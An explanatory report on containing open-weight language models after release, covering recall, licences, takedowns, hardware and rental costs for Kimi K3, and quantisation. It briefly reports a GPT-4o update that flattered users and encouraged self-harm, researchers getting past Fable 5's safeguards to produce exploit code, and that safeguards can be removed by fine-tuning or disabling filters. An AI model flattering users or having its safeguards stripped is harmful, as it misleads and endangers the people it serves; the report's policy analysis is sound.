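# Can open-weight language models be contained after release? Controls on training and controls on inference

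## Released weights, and what containing them would mean

An open-weight language model is one whose parameters anyone can download, copy, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine what the model outputs for a given input. Training sets their values, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama 4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 are examples. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prefer "open-weight" to "open source", which people often use for these models, because most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code.

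Users can reach a hosted model only through a service. The host keeps the weights on computers it controls, and users send and receive text over the internet. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 work this way. The host can monitor what users do, limit how much they use the model, change the model or switch it off. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run them without a host, on their own or rented machines, for as long as they keep the file.

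This difference matters more as open models improve. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones on prominent benchmarks. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, published that July, is within one generation of the leading American models by independent measures.

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, roughly the length of a short word. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which the model learns from trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller body of data. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions and decline harmful requests, and anyone else with the weights can fine-tune the model for their own purposes. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs.

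### What running and training a model cost

The unit for counting computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Two rules of thumb, which go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the FLOP for a model with N parameters:

- inference takes about 2N FLOP per token
- training takes about 6N FLOP per token

The 2 is there because a model processes a token by multiplying by each parameter once and adding the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Training starts with this forward pass, then runs a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change to reduce the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so the total is 2N + 4N = 6N. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, N is the number it uses.

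An illustrative model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs 2 × 70 × 10^9 = 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP to process each token. Training it took 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, as much computation as the finished model would need to process 45 trillion tokens, or 45 billion answers of a thousand tokens each. That is three times the number of training tokens, and the ratio is the same for a model of any size because the parameter count cancels in the division. Half a billion users would use that much computation after ninety answers each, while one person producing an answer every second would need about 1,400 years.

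The rules are approximate. Kaplan and colleagues' full formula for the forward pass has a second term, which grows with the amount of text the model has in view. They could ignore it because their models mostly processed 1,024 tokens at a time. The ratio of this term to 2N is the length of the text in tokens divided by twelve times the model's internal width. With a width of 8,192, which is plausible for a 70-billion-parameter model, the two terms are equal at about 98,000 tokens, so for very long documents the simple rule can give half the actual compute or less. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with scale, keeps the factor of 6 and adds a term for text length. A FLOP count also leaves out memory, which often determines whether someone can run a model at all.

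### Four aims under one word

"Containment" can refer to at least four aims: recalling the model, so that every copy comes back or stops working; limiting who can run it; limiting what users do with it, or how much they use it; and delaying access to it. A control can achieve one of these aims and fail at the rest. Two events in the summer of 2026 make it possible to check each aim against a hosted model and a published one.

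Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the US government issued an export control directive suspending access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company disabled both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

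The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and at first offered it only through its own platform. On 27 July it put the weights on Hugging Face, the main download site for AI models. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, that the download is 1.56 terabytes, and that seven providers were already serving the model that day.

**Recall.** Anthropic could withdraw its models within hours because every request went through a service that it could close. Moonshot could take down its download page, but copies on other people's machines would go on working. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two models from a single company, which rules out differences between firms as the explanation. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside testers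 found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same for everyone using its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has over three million downloads a month.

Even a complete recall withdraws only one model, and other models may share the ability that caused the alarm. The June directive followed a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reports that every other model it tested could produce that exploit, including several of its own weaker models and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but the general point doesn't depend on it.

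**Limiting who runs the model.** The directive asked Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone worldwide. A host can restrict particular groups of users only if it can identify them. A short list of known customers solves this problem, and from 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Kimi K3 has no such list, so the remaining limit on who runs it is the hardware. The blog Interconnected observed on the day of release that anyone with the "considerable" computing resources needed can run it without dealing with its maker.

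**Limiting what or how much users do.** Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and outputs. It blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases and sends the request to an older model, but it also raises more false alarms on ordinary coding. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and for the first week it let subscribers use at most half of their weekly allowance on the model. These controls all run on the host's computers. Moonshot, or any company that serves Kimi K3, can apply the same controls to its own customers, but those customers can switch providers or get the weights themselves. On a private machine, the owner decides which filters run. Casper and colleagues say that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable external filters, and that enough fine-tuning can undo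 the safeguards inside any model's weights.

Moonshot did control when it released Kimi K3's weights, and it used some of that control to delay. For the eleven days between announcement and release, Kimi K3 was a hosted model that Moonshot could have limited, changed or withdrawn. The company chose the release date and announced it in advance on a countdown page (Hugging Face, *Kimi-K3*, 2026). Delay helps if others use the time, for example to repair software that the model could attack, and a developer can extend it into a staged release that widens access step by step. But delay is only possible before the weights are out, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes release as one-directional because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that.

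### What licences and removals still achieve

A model is still subject to the law after its weights are published, and the terms of release bind some users. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page lets anyone copy, modify, run, fine-tune, redistribute and sell the model, but sets conditions for large businesses. A company that sells access to language models and whose group revenue exceeds 20 million US dollars over any twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions.

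A cloud company will probably respect these conditions, since it has a public price list, a legal department and assets to lose. Interconnected considers the revenue threshold so low that almost every cloud platform reselling models already exceeds it, which gives Moonshot some say over much of the commercial market. But the licence requires private users to obey the law, which they already had to do, and Moonshot has no routine way to learn that they exist. Some other developers write ethical restrictions into their licences, but NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, noted in its 2024 report on open weights that such terms can be hard to enforce.

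Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub can delete a model's page, which Bengio and colleagues judge a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. GitHub told NTIA that a file posted on the internet is obscure by default and becomes widely available only when platforms help people find it. The barrier is much weaker against a determined searcher. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which users pass pieces of a file to each other, so there is no central copy to delete.

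Large or heavily used models more often run in commercial data centres, so NTIA treats size as a factor in how well legal measures such as takedown requests work. By that reasoning, Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, is easier to restrict than a model that fits on a laptop. A takedown could interrupt the public services that offer it, but it wouldn't affect an organisation that had already copied the file to its own servers.

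### What openness is good for

Any control on release gives up some of the benefits of published weights. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and published weights let people without that money build on them. Bengio and colleagues mention adaptation to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. Hospitals, banks and others with confidential records can run a model on their own premises without sending data to an outside company. Researchers benefit too, including some who work on safety. Tse and colleagues point out that some interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, needs direct access to the parameters. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims about its model, although they can't repeat the training without the data and code.

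Released weights also affect the distribution of power. On 12 June customers around the world lost a product they relied on because one government issued an order over a flaw that the supplier considered minor. A downloaded model can't be taken away like that. Sharma reports that Malaysian officials describe Chinese open-weight models as "something you can control", and thinks it is reasonable for countries to adopt them for control and cost. But Sharma cautions that this independence covers only the file, since a country that builds on one company's models still needs chips, cloud services and, above all, the next release.

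Most of these benefits, like the risks, arise because users can run the model without going through anyone else. A measure that let a developer intervene in private copies to stop misuse would also end the privacy and the security of supply. Bengio and colleagues allow that the benefits of releasing models too weak to be dangerous may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. The case for restriction therefore concerns the most capable models.

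### The argument for acting before release

Put as a series of steps, that case runs as follows:

1. Nobody can recall copies of weights once a developer has published them.
2. Whoever holds a copy can run it unseen.
3. The hardware for running it is within reach of the people whose misuse would matter most.
4. Limits on inference therefore do not bind those people.
5. Training a comparable model costs far more than running one and is more visible, so controls can bind there.

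If all five hold, effective controls have to be applied before release. In 2024, NTIA made the weaker claim that restrictions on availability work best on models that are not yet widely released.

The least disputed step is that released weights cannot be recalled. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, co-developed the framework by Tse and colleagues that describes release as one-directional, so the claim does not come only from opponents of openness. Running a copy unseen is harder for anyone who has to rent the machines, because the compute provider knows that a customer is using a lot of hardware, even if it doesn't know why. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control on publication but argues that export controls can still work afterwards if applied at the right chokepoints.

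The hardware premise is probably the weakest, and it depends on who "the people whose misuse would matter most" are. Tse and colleagues argue that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Size alone may contain a model as large as Kimi K3 for a while if the main worry is a lone amateur, but it does little to stop a state or a rich criminal group. This protection can also weaken after release, because people can shrink a model or transfer its abilities to a smaller one.

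Step 4 is only as strong as the two premises before it. Readers can also easily take "do not bind" too strongly, since a measure that fails against an intelligence service may still stop many casual users, as takedowns seem to.

The last step holds for pretraining, which took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the example model, but not for all training. Fine-tuning the same model on 15 million tokens takes the same 6N FLOP per token, so it needs only a millionth of the pretraining compute. Even for pretraining, cost and visibility help only a government with authority over the developer. The June directive worked because Anthropic is an American company. A comparable order to Moonshot would have to come from the Chinese government. Sharma reports that it is said to be considering export controls on the weights of its laboratories' most advanced models.

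## What it takes to run a released model

The argument for acting before release assumes that the people whose misuse would matter most can get the hardware to run the model. The main requirement is enough memory to hold the weights, because a machine without it may not run the model at all, while slow chips only make the model take longer to answer.

### The memory formula

The weights take up

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

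because a byte is eight bits. At 16 bits per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes up 140 gigabytes. At 4 bits it takes up 35 gigabytes, and each parameter is less precise.

A running model also needs a cache, which holds intermediate results for the tokens in view so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. For most models the cache takes up

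memory in bytes = bytes per token × tokens in view × number of users

Everyone using a machine shares one copy of the weights, but each user needs a separate cache. The size of the weights therefore determines the smallest machine that can run the model, and the size of the caches limits how many people that machine can serve at once.

### Why a mixture-of-experts model needs so much memory

Nearly every layer of Kimi K3 contains 896 "experts", which are separate blocks of parameters, and a small router selects 16 of them for each token. Every token also passes through two shared experts and the rest of the network. According to Moonshot AI's model card, 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, or 3.7%, are active for each token. By the 2N rule, each token takes about 2.1 × 10^11 FLOP. That is about 1.5 times what the 70-billion-parameter model needs, although Kimi K3 is 40 times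 as large.

The memory requirement doesn't shrink in the same way, because the next token may go to different experts. If the router picked at random, 64 tokens would use about 68% of the experts in a layer and 256 tokens about 99%. The chip maker AMD (2026) therefore keeps all the experts in memory in its set-up for Kimi K3. So the memory formula uses the total parameter count, not the active one.

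For Kimi K3 at 4 bits, the formula gives 1.4 terabytes, but the download is 1.56 terabytes. About half of the difference is because Moonshot AI stored the 896 experts in 4 bits but left most of the remaining parameters, about 57 billion, at 16 bits. The other half comes from the extra 8-bit scaling number shared by each group of 32 four-bit parameters.

Kimi K3's cache is small for a model of its size, because 69 of its 93 layers keep a fixed-length record however long the text is. The other 24 layers each store 576 numbers per token. At one byte per number, they take up about 14 kilobytes per token, or 14.5 gigabytes for a text of a million tokens.

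### The machines that can hold Kimi K3

Large models run on GPUs, graphics processors with their own fast memory. The largest-memory GPUs on general sale hold 288 gigabytes each, and cloud companies usually rent them in machines of eight. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a popular free program for serving models, recommends eight Nvidia B300s or eight AMD MI355Xs as the easiest way to run Kimi K3. AMD calculates that the weights and the cache for a single text of one million tokens fill 71% of the memory on eight MI355Xs.

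Six such GPUs could hold the model for one user, but the practical minimum is eight. *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* (Dugan, 2026) explains that the software splits each layer evenly across two, four or eight GPUs, and that cloud companies tend to rent these chips singly or in eights.

Slightly older chips need more machines. Eight Nvidia B200s have 1,536 gigabytes of memory, about 25 gigabytes too little, so the user has to rent sixteen. *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from the GPU rental company Spheron, describes a set-up with 32 of the still older H100s that produced 5.8 tokens per second for one user and 14 per second for four users combined. At Spheron's rate of $70.40 an hour for 32 H100s, the four-user set-up costs about $1,400 per million tokens. Spheron expects better-connected H100s to be somewhat faster, but someone limited to old chips would still pay far more per token.

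Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) for running a large service, because inference is more efficient when more chips share fast connections. Smaller installations also work. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by Umans, a company that hosts models for others, describes one with two machines of eight B300s each.

The same hardware can also run newer, better models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more computation spent on the later stages of training. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives the same parameter counts as for Kimi K3, so anyone who could run Kimi K3, released in July, could run its successor without buying or renting more hardware.

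### From an hourly rent to a price per token

On 12 November 2026, Spheron charged $53.92 an hour for eight B300s at its "spot" price, which is for capacity that the provider can take back without notice. In July, Dugan put the cost of a machine with eight of AMD's MI350X chips at about $38 an hour.

The cost of a token depends on how many tokens the machine produces per hour, which depends on how many users it serves at once. Openzeka (2026), a Turkish distributor of Nvidia hardware, measured this effect on a machine with eight B300s. The table combines Openzeka's speeds with Spheron's price.

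| Simultaneous users | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 101 | $148 |
| 4 | 73 | 293 | $51 |
| 16 | 44 | 703 | $21 |
| 64 | 27 | 1,759 | $8.50 |

With 64 users, each of them waits almost four times as long for an answer, but a token costs one seventeenth as much.

The saving is possible because the chips can process tokens much faster than they can read the model's weights from memory. To produce one token for one user, they have to read all the active weights, which for Kimi K3 is about 140 gigabytes. Eight MI355Xs can read 64 terabytes per second, enough to read those weights at most about 450 times a second. Their arithmetic units could in theory handle almost 390,000 tokens a second, so with a single user they are idle nearly all the time. When many users' requests run together, the chips can read a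 block of weights once and use it for every token that needs it. The gain is smaller than the number of users because their tokens go to different experts, and the chips have to read those as well.

A lone user can recover some of the loss through speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Openzeka found that this raised the speed for one user from 101 to 188 tokens per second, which lowers the cost to about $80 per million tokens. With 64 users, it made the service slower.

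Openzeka's requests were short, with 128 tokens in and 128 out, and longer ones can cost much more. The cloud company Lambda ran 32 requests at once, each with 8,192 tokens in and 2,048 out, on sixteen B200s and got only 298 output tokens per second. At Spheron's B200 price, that is about $78 per million output tokens.

Experienced operators do far better. In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis measured Kimi K3 on long coding tasks. Its *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives a cost of $0.10 per million tokens when each user receives 50 tokens per second, and $0.31 at 200 tokens per second. These figures can't go in the table because they count input tokens as well as output, and input is much cheaper to process. They also assume a rent of $2.26 per GPU-hour, a third of what Spheron charged in November. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* gives $0.11 at 50 tokens per second for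 a rack of 72 connected GPUs. The larger system therefore had no cost advantage at that speed, although its GPUs were of a slightly older type.

Most people who use Kimi K3 will never rent a machine, since a host can spread the cost over thousands of customers. Moonshot AI charges $3 per million input tokens, $0.30 per million for input still cached from recent requests, and $15 per million output tokens. Dugan compares these prices with the cost of reserving a machine, about $27,800 a month. Renting the machine saves money only if it produces more than about 1.8 billion output tokens a month, an average of about 700 per second. Someone who uses 50 million tokens a month would pay a host $750 at most, so it takes about 40 such users to justify the machine.

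Dugan estimates that one machine can handle at least 40 requests at a time, even with a million tokens of context each, but this assumes that the GPUs divide the cache between them. In AMD's set-up, every GPU keeps a full copy of the cache, and based on AMD's memory figures, the machine would have room for about six such requests. The limit matters much less for shorter texts.

### What fits on one graphics card

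A gaming card with 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory is too small for Kimi K3 but can hold a model of about 27 billion parameters, which takes up 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Two of the leading open models of that size in late 2026 are Qwen3.8-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports that Inkling 2 Mini scores higher on most published coding benchmarks and generates about 200 tokens per second on two older gaming cards. But it ranked below Qwen in the first independent test on real coding work because it read the code without editing any files.

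Inkling 2 Mini is a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion per token. This suits laptops, which have slow memory. A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes per second from memory could generate at most 7 tokens per second with Qwen3.8-27B, because it has to read all 13.5 gigabytes of the model for each token. With Inkling 2 Mini, it would read about 1.5 gigabytes per token and could generate more than 60 tokens per second.

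In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that a single top gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warned that the gap in real use may be longer because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, and the Inkling test is an example of how that can happen. Epoch AI also found that open models of any size have lagged the best models by an average of four months since January 2026. The two estimates use different measures, but they suggest that someone restricted to one card is a few months to most of a year behind someone who can rent a large machine.

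One card can also run a much larger model if the computer has enough ordinary memory to hold the experts. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes a test in which the company Axel Labs ran the 748-billion-parameter DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a single gaming card this way. By the formula, the weights need at least 374 gigabytes of memory, far more than a normal home computer has but not unusual for a server.

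In principle, a server with 2 terabytes of ordinary memory could hold Kimi K3 too, but the model would run slowly. If the memory delivered 500 gigabytes per second, a rough figure for a large server, reading 140 gigabytes for each token would limit the model to three or four tokens per second, or about 100,000 tokens in an eight-hour night. That is enough for some long documents but very little for an agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps and rereads its own notes.

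### What a fixed level of capability costs

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The researchers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. A full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. AISI estimated the cost at $46 for Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

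These figures are based on the prices developers advertise for their own services. AISI ran the open models elsewhere and cautions that the real cost of computation may vary. Models also achieve different results with the same number of tokens. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far through the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was already behind the frontier.

AISI's shorter tasks allow a fairer comparison, because AISI calculated the cost per task for those that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open one, cost $0.28. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and the open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The models in each pair performed about equally well on the shorter tasks overall, and the open one came out four or five months after the closed one. In that time, the price of roughly the same ability fell about 45-fold in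 one case and 2.5-fold in the other. Two pairs of models in one field can't establish a rate, and part of the difference in price may be profit margin.

Epoch AI sees the same trend more broadly. In its review of 2025, it expected that any capability available at the time would soon be very cheap if the trends continued. The price of a given capability falls mainly because newer models reach it with less computation. The best open models are not getting cheaper, though. Moonshot AI charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, compared with $4 for its earlier Kimi K2.6.

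Hardware rents can rise. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Spheron's spot price for H100s doubled in a single afternoon. A shortage could keep prices high for a while, but it would also affect legitimate users and wouldn't affect people who already own a suitable machine.

### A private person, a small firm and a state

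**A private person** can afford to run Kimi K3 for a short time. At Spheron's November price, $1,000 buys 18.5 hours on eight B300s, during which a single conversation would produce 6.7 million tokens. But one person can also run many agents at once, as Dugan points out, and so get the lower price per token that comes with serving many users. With 64 short streams running in parallel, the same $1,000 buys about 117 million tokens. The user also needs the skill to set up the server, although published guides give the exact commands.

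Renting, however, means dealing with a company that takes payment and may check the customer's identity. Someone who wants to avoid that has to use their own computer, which for most people means running a weaker model or a very slow one. In late 2026, a private person can therefore run a model unseen if it fits on a gaming card, but usually not one of the strongest open models. If the lag of 6 to 12 months persists, this limit protects against each new level of ability for less than a year.

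**A small firm** can run Kimi K3 continuously. Dugan's price for a reserved machine is about $334,000 a year, a large but ordinary expense for a business with a few dozen heavy users. A criminal group with similar income could pay it too. To avoid monitoring, the group might accept paying more than a host would charge and leaving the machine idle most of the day. Its main obstacle is access to the hardware, because it still has to find a provider or seller willing to deal with it.

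**A state** could easily afford to run the model. Renting 64 B300s, the scale Moonshot recommends, would cost about $430 an hour at Spheron's rate, or $3.8 million a year. A state can also buy the chips and run them in its own buildings, unless export controls prevent it from buying American ones. In that case it may be able to use Huawei's, since TechNode reports that Huawei has announced software support for running Kimi K3.1 Pro on two generations of its AI systems. The number of people the state could serve would then depend on how many Huawei chips it could get, but a few machines would be enough for an intelligence service.

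## Quantisation: storing the weights in fewer bits

The amount of hardware needed to run a model can fall after its release. Anyone with the weights can quantise them, which means storing each parameter in fewer bits, so the copy fits on a machine with less memory. Quantisation rounds the parameters, so the copy behaves slightly differently from the original.

### Rounding one block by hand

A parameter stored in b bits can take at most 2^b values: 65,536 at 16 bits, 256 at 8 bits and 16 at 4 bits. Quantisation software divides the parameters into small blocks and rounds each block separately. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, use a common version of the procedure:

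1. Find the smallest and largest parameters in the block.
2. Divide the distance between them by 2^b − 1. The result is the scale, the gap between one permitted level and the next.
3. Replace each parameter with the number of the nearest level, counting up from 0.
4. Store these whole numbers, along with the block's scale and starting point.

If a block of six parameters stored at 4 bits ranges from −0.30 to 0.45, the scale is 0.75 ÷ 15 = 0.05. To run the model, the software multiplies each stored number by 0.05 and subtracts 0.30.

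| Original | Stored number | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| −0.19 | 2 | −0.20 | −0.01 |
| −0.07 | 5 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| 0.02 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| 0.13 | 9 | 0.15 | +0.02 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 0.45 | 0 |

The error can't exceed half the scale, which is 0.025 here. For the same block, the limit would be 0.0015 at 8 bits, 0.054 at 3 bits and 0.125 at 2 bits. Below 4 bits, each bit removed more than doubles the limit. At 2 bits, −0.07 and 0.02 would both be reconstructed as −0.05.

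One unusually large parameter can make the others in its block less accurate. If the 0.45 were 4.20, the scale would rise to 0.30 and three of the other five parameters would come back as zero. Smaller blocks limit this damage, but every block has to store its own scale. Kimi K3's 4-bit format, MXFP4, stores an 8-bit scale for every 32 parameters, so it takes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per parameter. *QATFactory* (2026), which describes software for training quantised models, gives 4.5 bits for NVIDIA's NVFP4 format, whose blocks hold 16 parameters. The 70-billion-parameter example takes up 37 gigabytes at 4.25 bits, compared with 35 at 4 bits.

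Better methods also account for how rounding affects the model's output. GPTQ rounds the parameters in turn and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error so far. AWQ rescales the parameters that affect the output most, so that they lose less precision. Both need some sample text to measure these effects, but Liu and colleagues used only 128 short passages.

### Training with the rounding in place

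Most quantised copies come from rounding a finished model. Third parties often make these copies with a single command, according to *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026).

A developer can instead use quantisation-aware training, which applies the rounding while the model is being trained. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a model trained this way. In each forward pass, the software rounds the weights in blocks of 32 and calculates the output from the rounded values, so the error used in training includes the effect of rounding. The backward pass calculates how to adjust the parameters, but a tiny change to a parameter usually leaves its rounded value the same and so has no effect on the error. The software therefore ignores the rounding in this pass and adjusts the unrounded parameters as if they had produced the output. Over many updates, the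 model arrives at parameters that still work well when rounded.

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 this way starting with supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. Dugan explains that running Kimi K3 at 8 or 16 bits therefore doesn't improve its quality, although it can help with older hardware or software.

The method matters most at very low bit widths. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) compares the two methods on Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. The model solved 4.8% of MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems of mixed difficulty, when its weights were rounded to 2 bits after training, and 78.3% when it was trained for 2 bits. Even at 3 bits, the specially trained version averaged about 8 points below the 16-bit original on reasoning tests. Training also takes far more computation than rounding, so people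 who make low-bit copies of other companies' models usually just round the weights.

### What is lost at 8, 4 and 3 bits

Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that works through problems step by step before answering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the best quantisation method at each bit width. AIME is a hard mathematics competition for American school students, GSM8K contains primary-school word problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The average also includes MATH-500 and a set of graduate-level science questions.

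| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | AIME | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB | 59.2 | 94.1 | 54.5 | 74.1 |
| 8 | 70 GB | 59.2 | 94.5 | 54.5 | 74.4 |
| 4 | 35 GB | 52.5 | 93.9 | 53.4 | 71.5 |
| 3 | 26 GB | 42.5 | 93.5 | 45.2 | 66.9 |

Halving the memory by storing the weights in 8 bits caused no measurable loss in performance, even though the 8-bit version also rounded the cache and the model's intermediate results. At 4 bits the model still did primary-school arithmetic almost perfectly, but it solved 63 of the 120 AIME problems instead of 71. At 3 bits it solved 51. Performance probably drops first on hard problems because they take long chains of reasoning, in which small errors can build up.

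*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) found the same order with newer models. For Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, four ways of rounding to 4 bits gave average reasoning scores between 74.1 and 77.3, compared with 74.8 for the original. Most of the tests had only 100 questions, so those differences could easily be chance. At 3 bits the scores ranged from 64.4 to 74.7, so the choice of method at 3 bits mattered more than the step from 16 bits to 4. Scores for general knowledge and common sense fell by at most about four points. In a test of using software tools over several turns of conversation, the score fell from 55.9% to 54.1% at 4 bits and 47.3% at 3 bits. The much smaller Qwen3-4B fell from 52.1% to 31.4% at 3 bits in the same test.

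Lian and colleagues also found that quantised models produce longer reasoning. At 4 bits, Qwen3-30B used between 4% and 43% more reasoning tokens, depending on the method, which offsets some of the saving per token. Liu and colleagues, however, found longer reasoning only below 4 bits.

Bit width does not reliably predict how much performance a particular copy loses. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B answered 95.3% of questions about patient records correctly at 16 bits and 92.1% at 4 bits, while its peak memory use fell from 148 to 54 gigabytes. An 8-bit version of the same model scored only 65.1%. That result is unusual. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarises over 500,000 evaluations of the Llama 3.1 models, in which the two 8-bit formats lost between nothing and 3%, and 4-bit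 weights often did as well as 8-bit ones.

At 2 bits, ordinary rounding destroys most of a small model's ability. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MobileLLM-1B, which has about a billion parameters, averages 61.2% on eight multiple-choice tests at 4 bits, 55.5% at 3 bits and 41.6% at 2 bits. Guessing would score about 35%.

### How far the saving can go

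For a fixed amount of memory, a larger model at 4 bits usually does better than a smaller one at 16. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model at 4 bits completed 80.0% of tasks in about 6.5 gigabytes, compared with 81.3% at 16 bits. The 4-bit version was smaller, faster and more accurate than the 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. But *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) finds that below 4 bits, extra parameters no longer make up for the damage from rounding.

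Quantisation cuts the memory for a 16-bit model to about a quarter, with a modest loss of quality. Even in theory, rounding each parameter separately can't go below one bit, a sixteenth of the original size. At one bit per parameter, Kimi K3 would still take up 350 gigabytes, and a gaming card with 24 gigabytes has room for only 0.07 bits per parameter.

Kimi K3's released weights already include most of the practical saving from quantisation. At 16 bits they would take up 5.6 terabytes, but the download is 1.56 terabytes. Unsloth, a company that makes software for running and fine-tuning open models, has compressed them further and measured how often the smaller copies and the original rank the same next token first. An 861-gigabyte copy agrees with the original 90% of the time, and a 594-gigabyte copy 79%. Some disagreements are harmless, such as a choice between synonyms, but at 79% the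 two models differ on about one token in five. Unsloth recommends the smallest copy as a good balance of size and quality, though it is assessing its own work.

These copies widen access. The 861-gigabyte copy would fit on four of the largest GPUs instead of eight, and Unsloth says that a high-memory Apple desktop linked to a second machine with 128 gigabytes can run Kimi K3. Someone who wants to avoid cloud companies could use such equipment if they accept the lower quality.

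A sensible starting point for a regulator estimating who can run a new model is its size at 4 bits, whatever precision the developer publishes. If the model is released at 16 bits, usable copies a quarter of the size will probably appear soon afterwards. After a 4-bit release, most of any later fall in the cost of running a model with the same ability has to come from other sources, such as cheaper hardware or smaller models trained from larger ones.

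### Whether rounding weakens safeguards

A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests depends on its weights, so rounding them can change that tendency. The effect varies so much that refusals increase in some studies and decrease in others.

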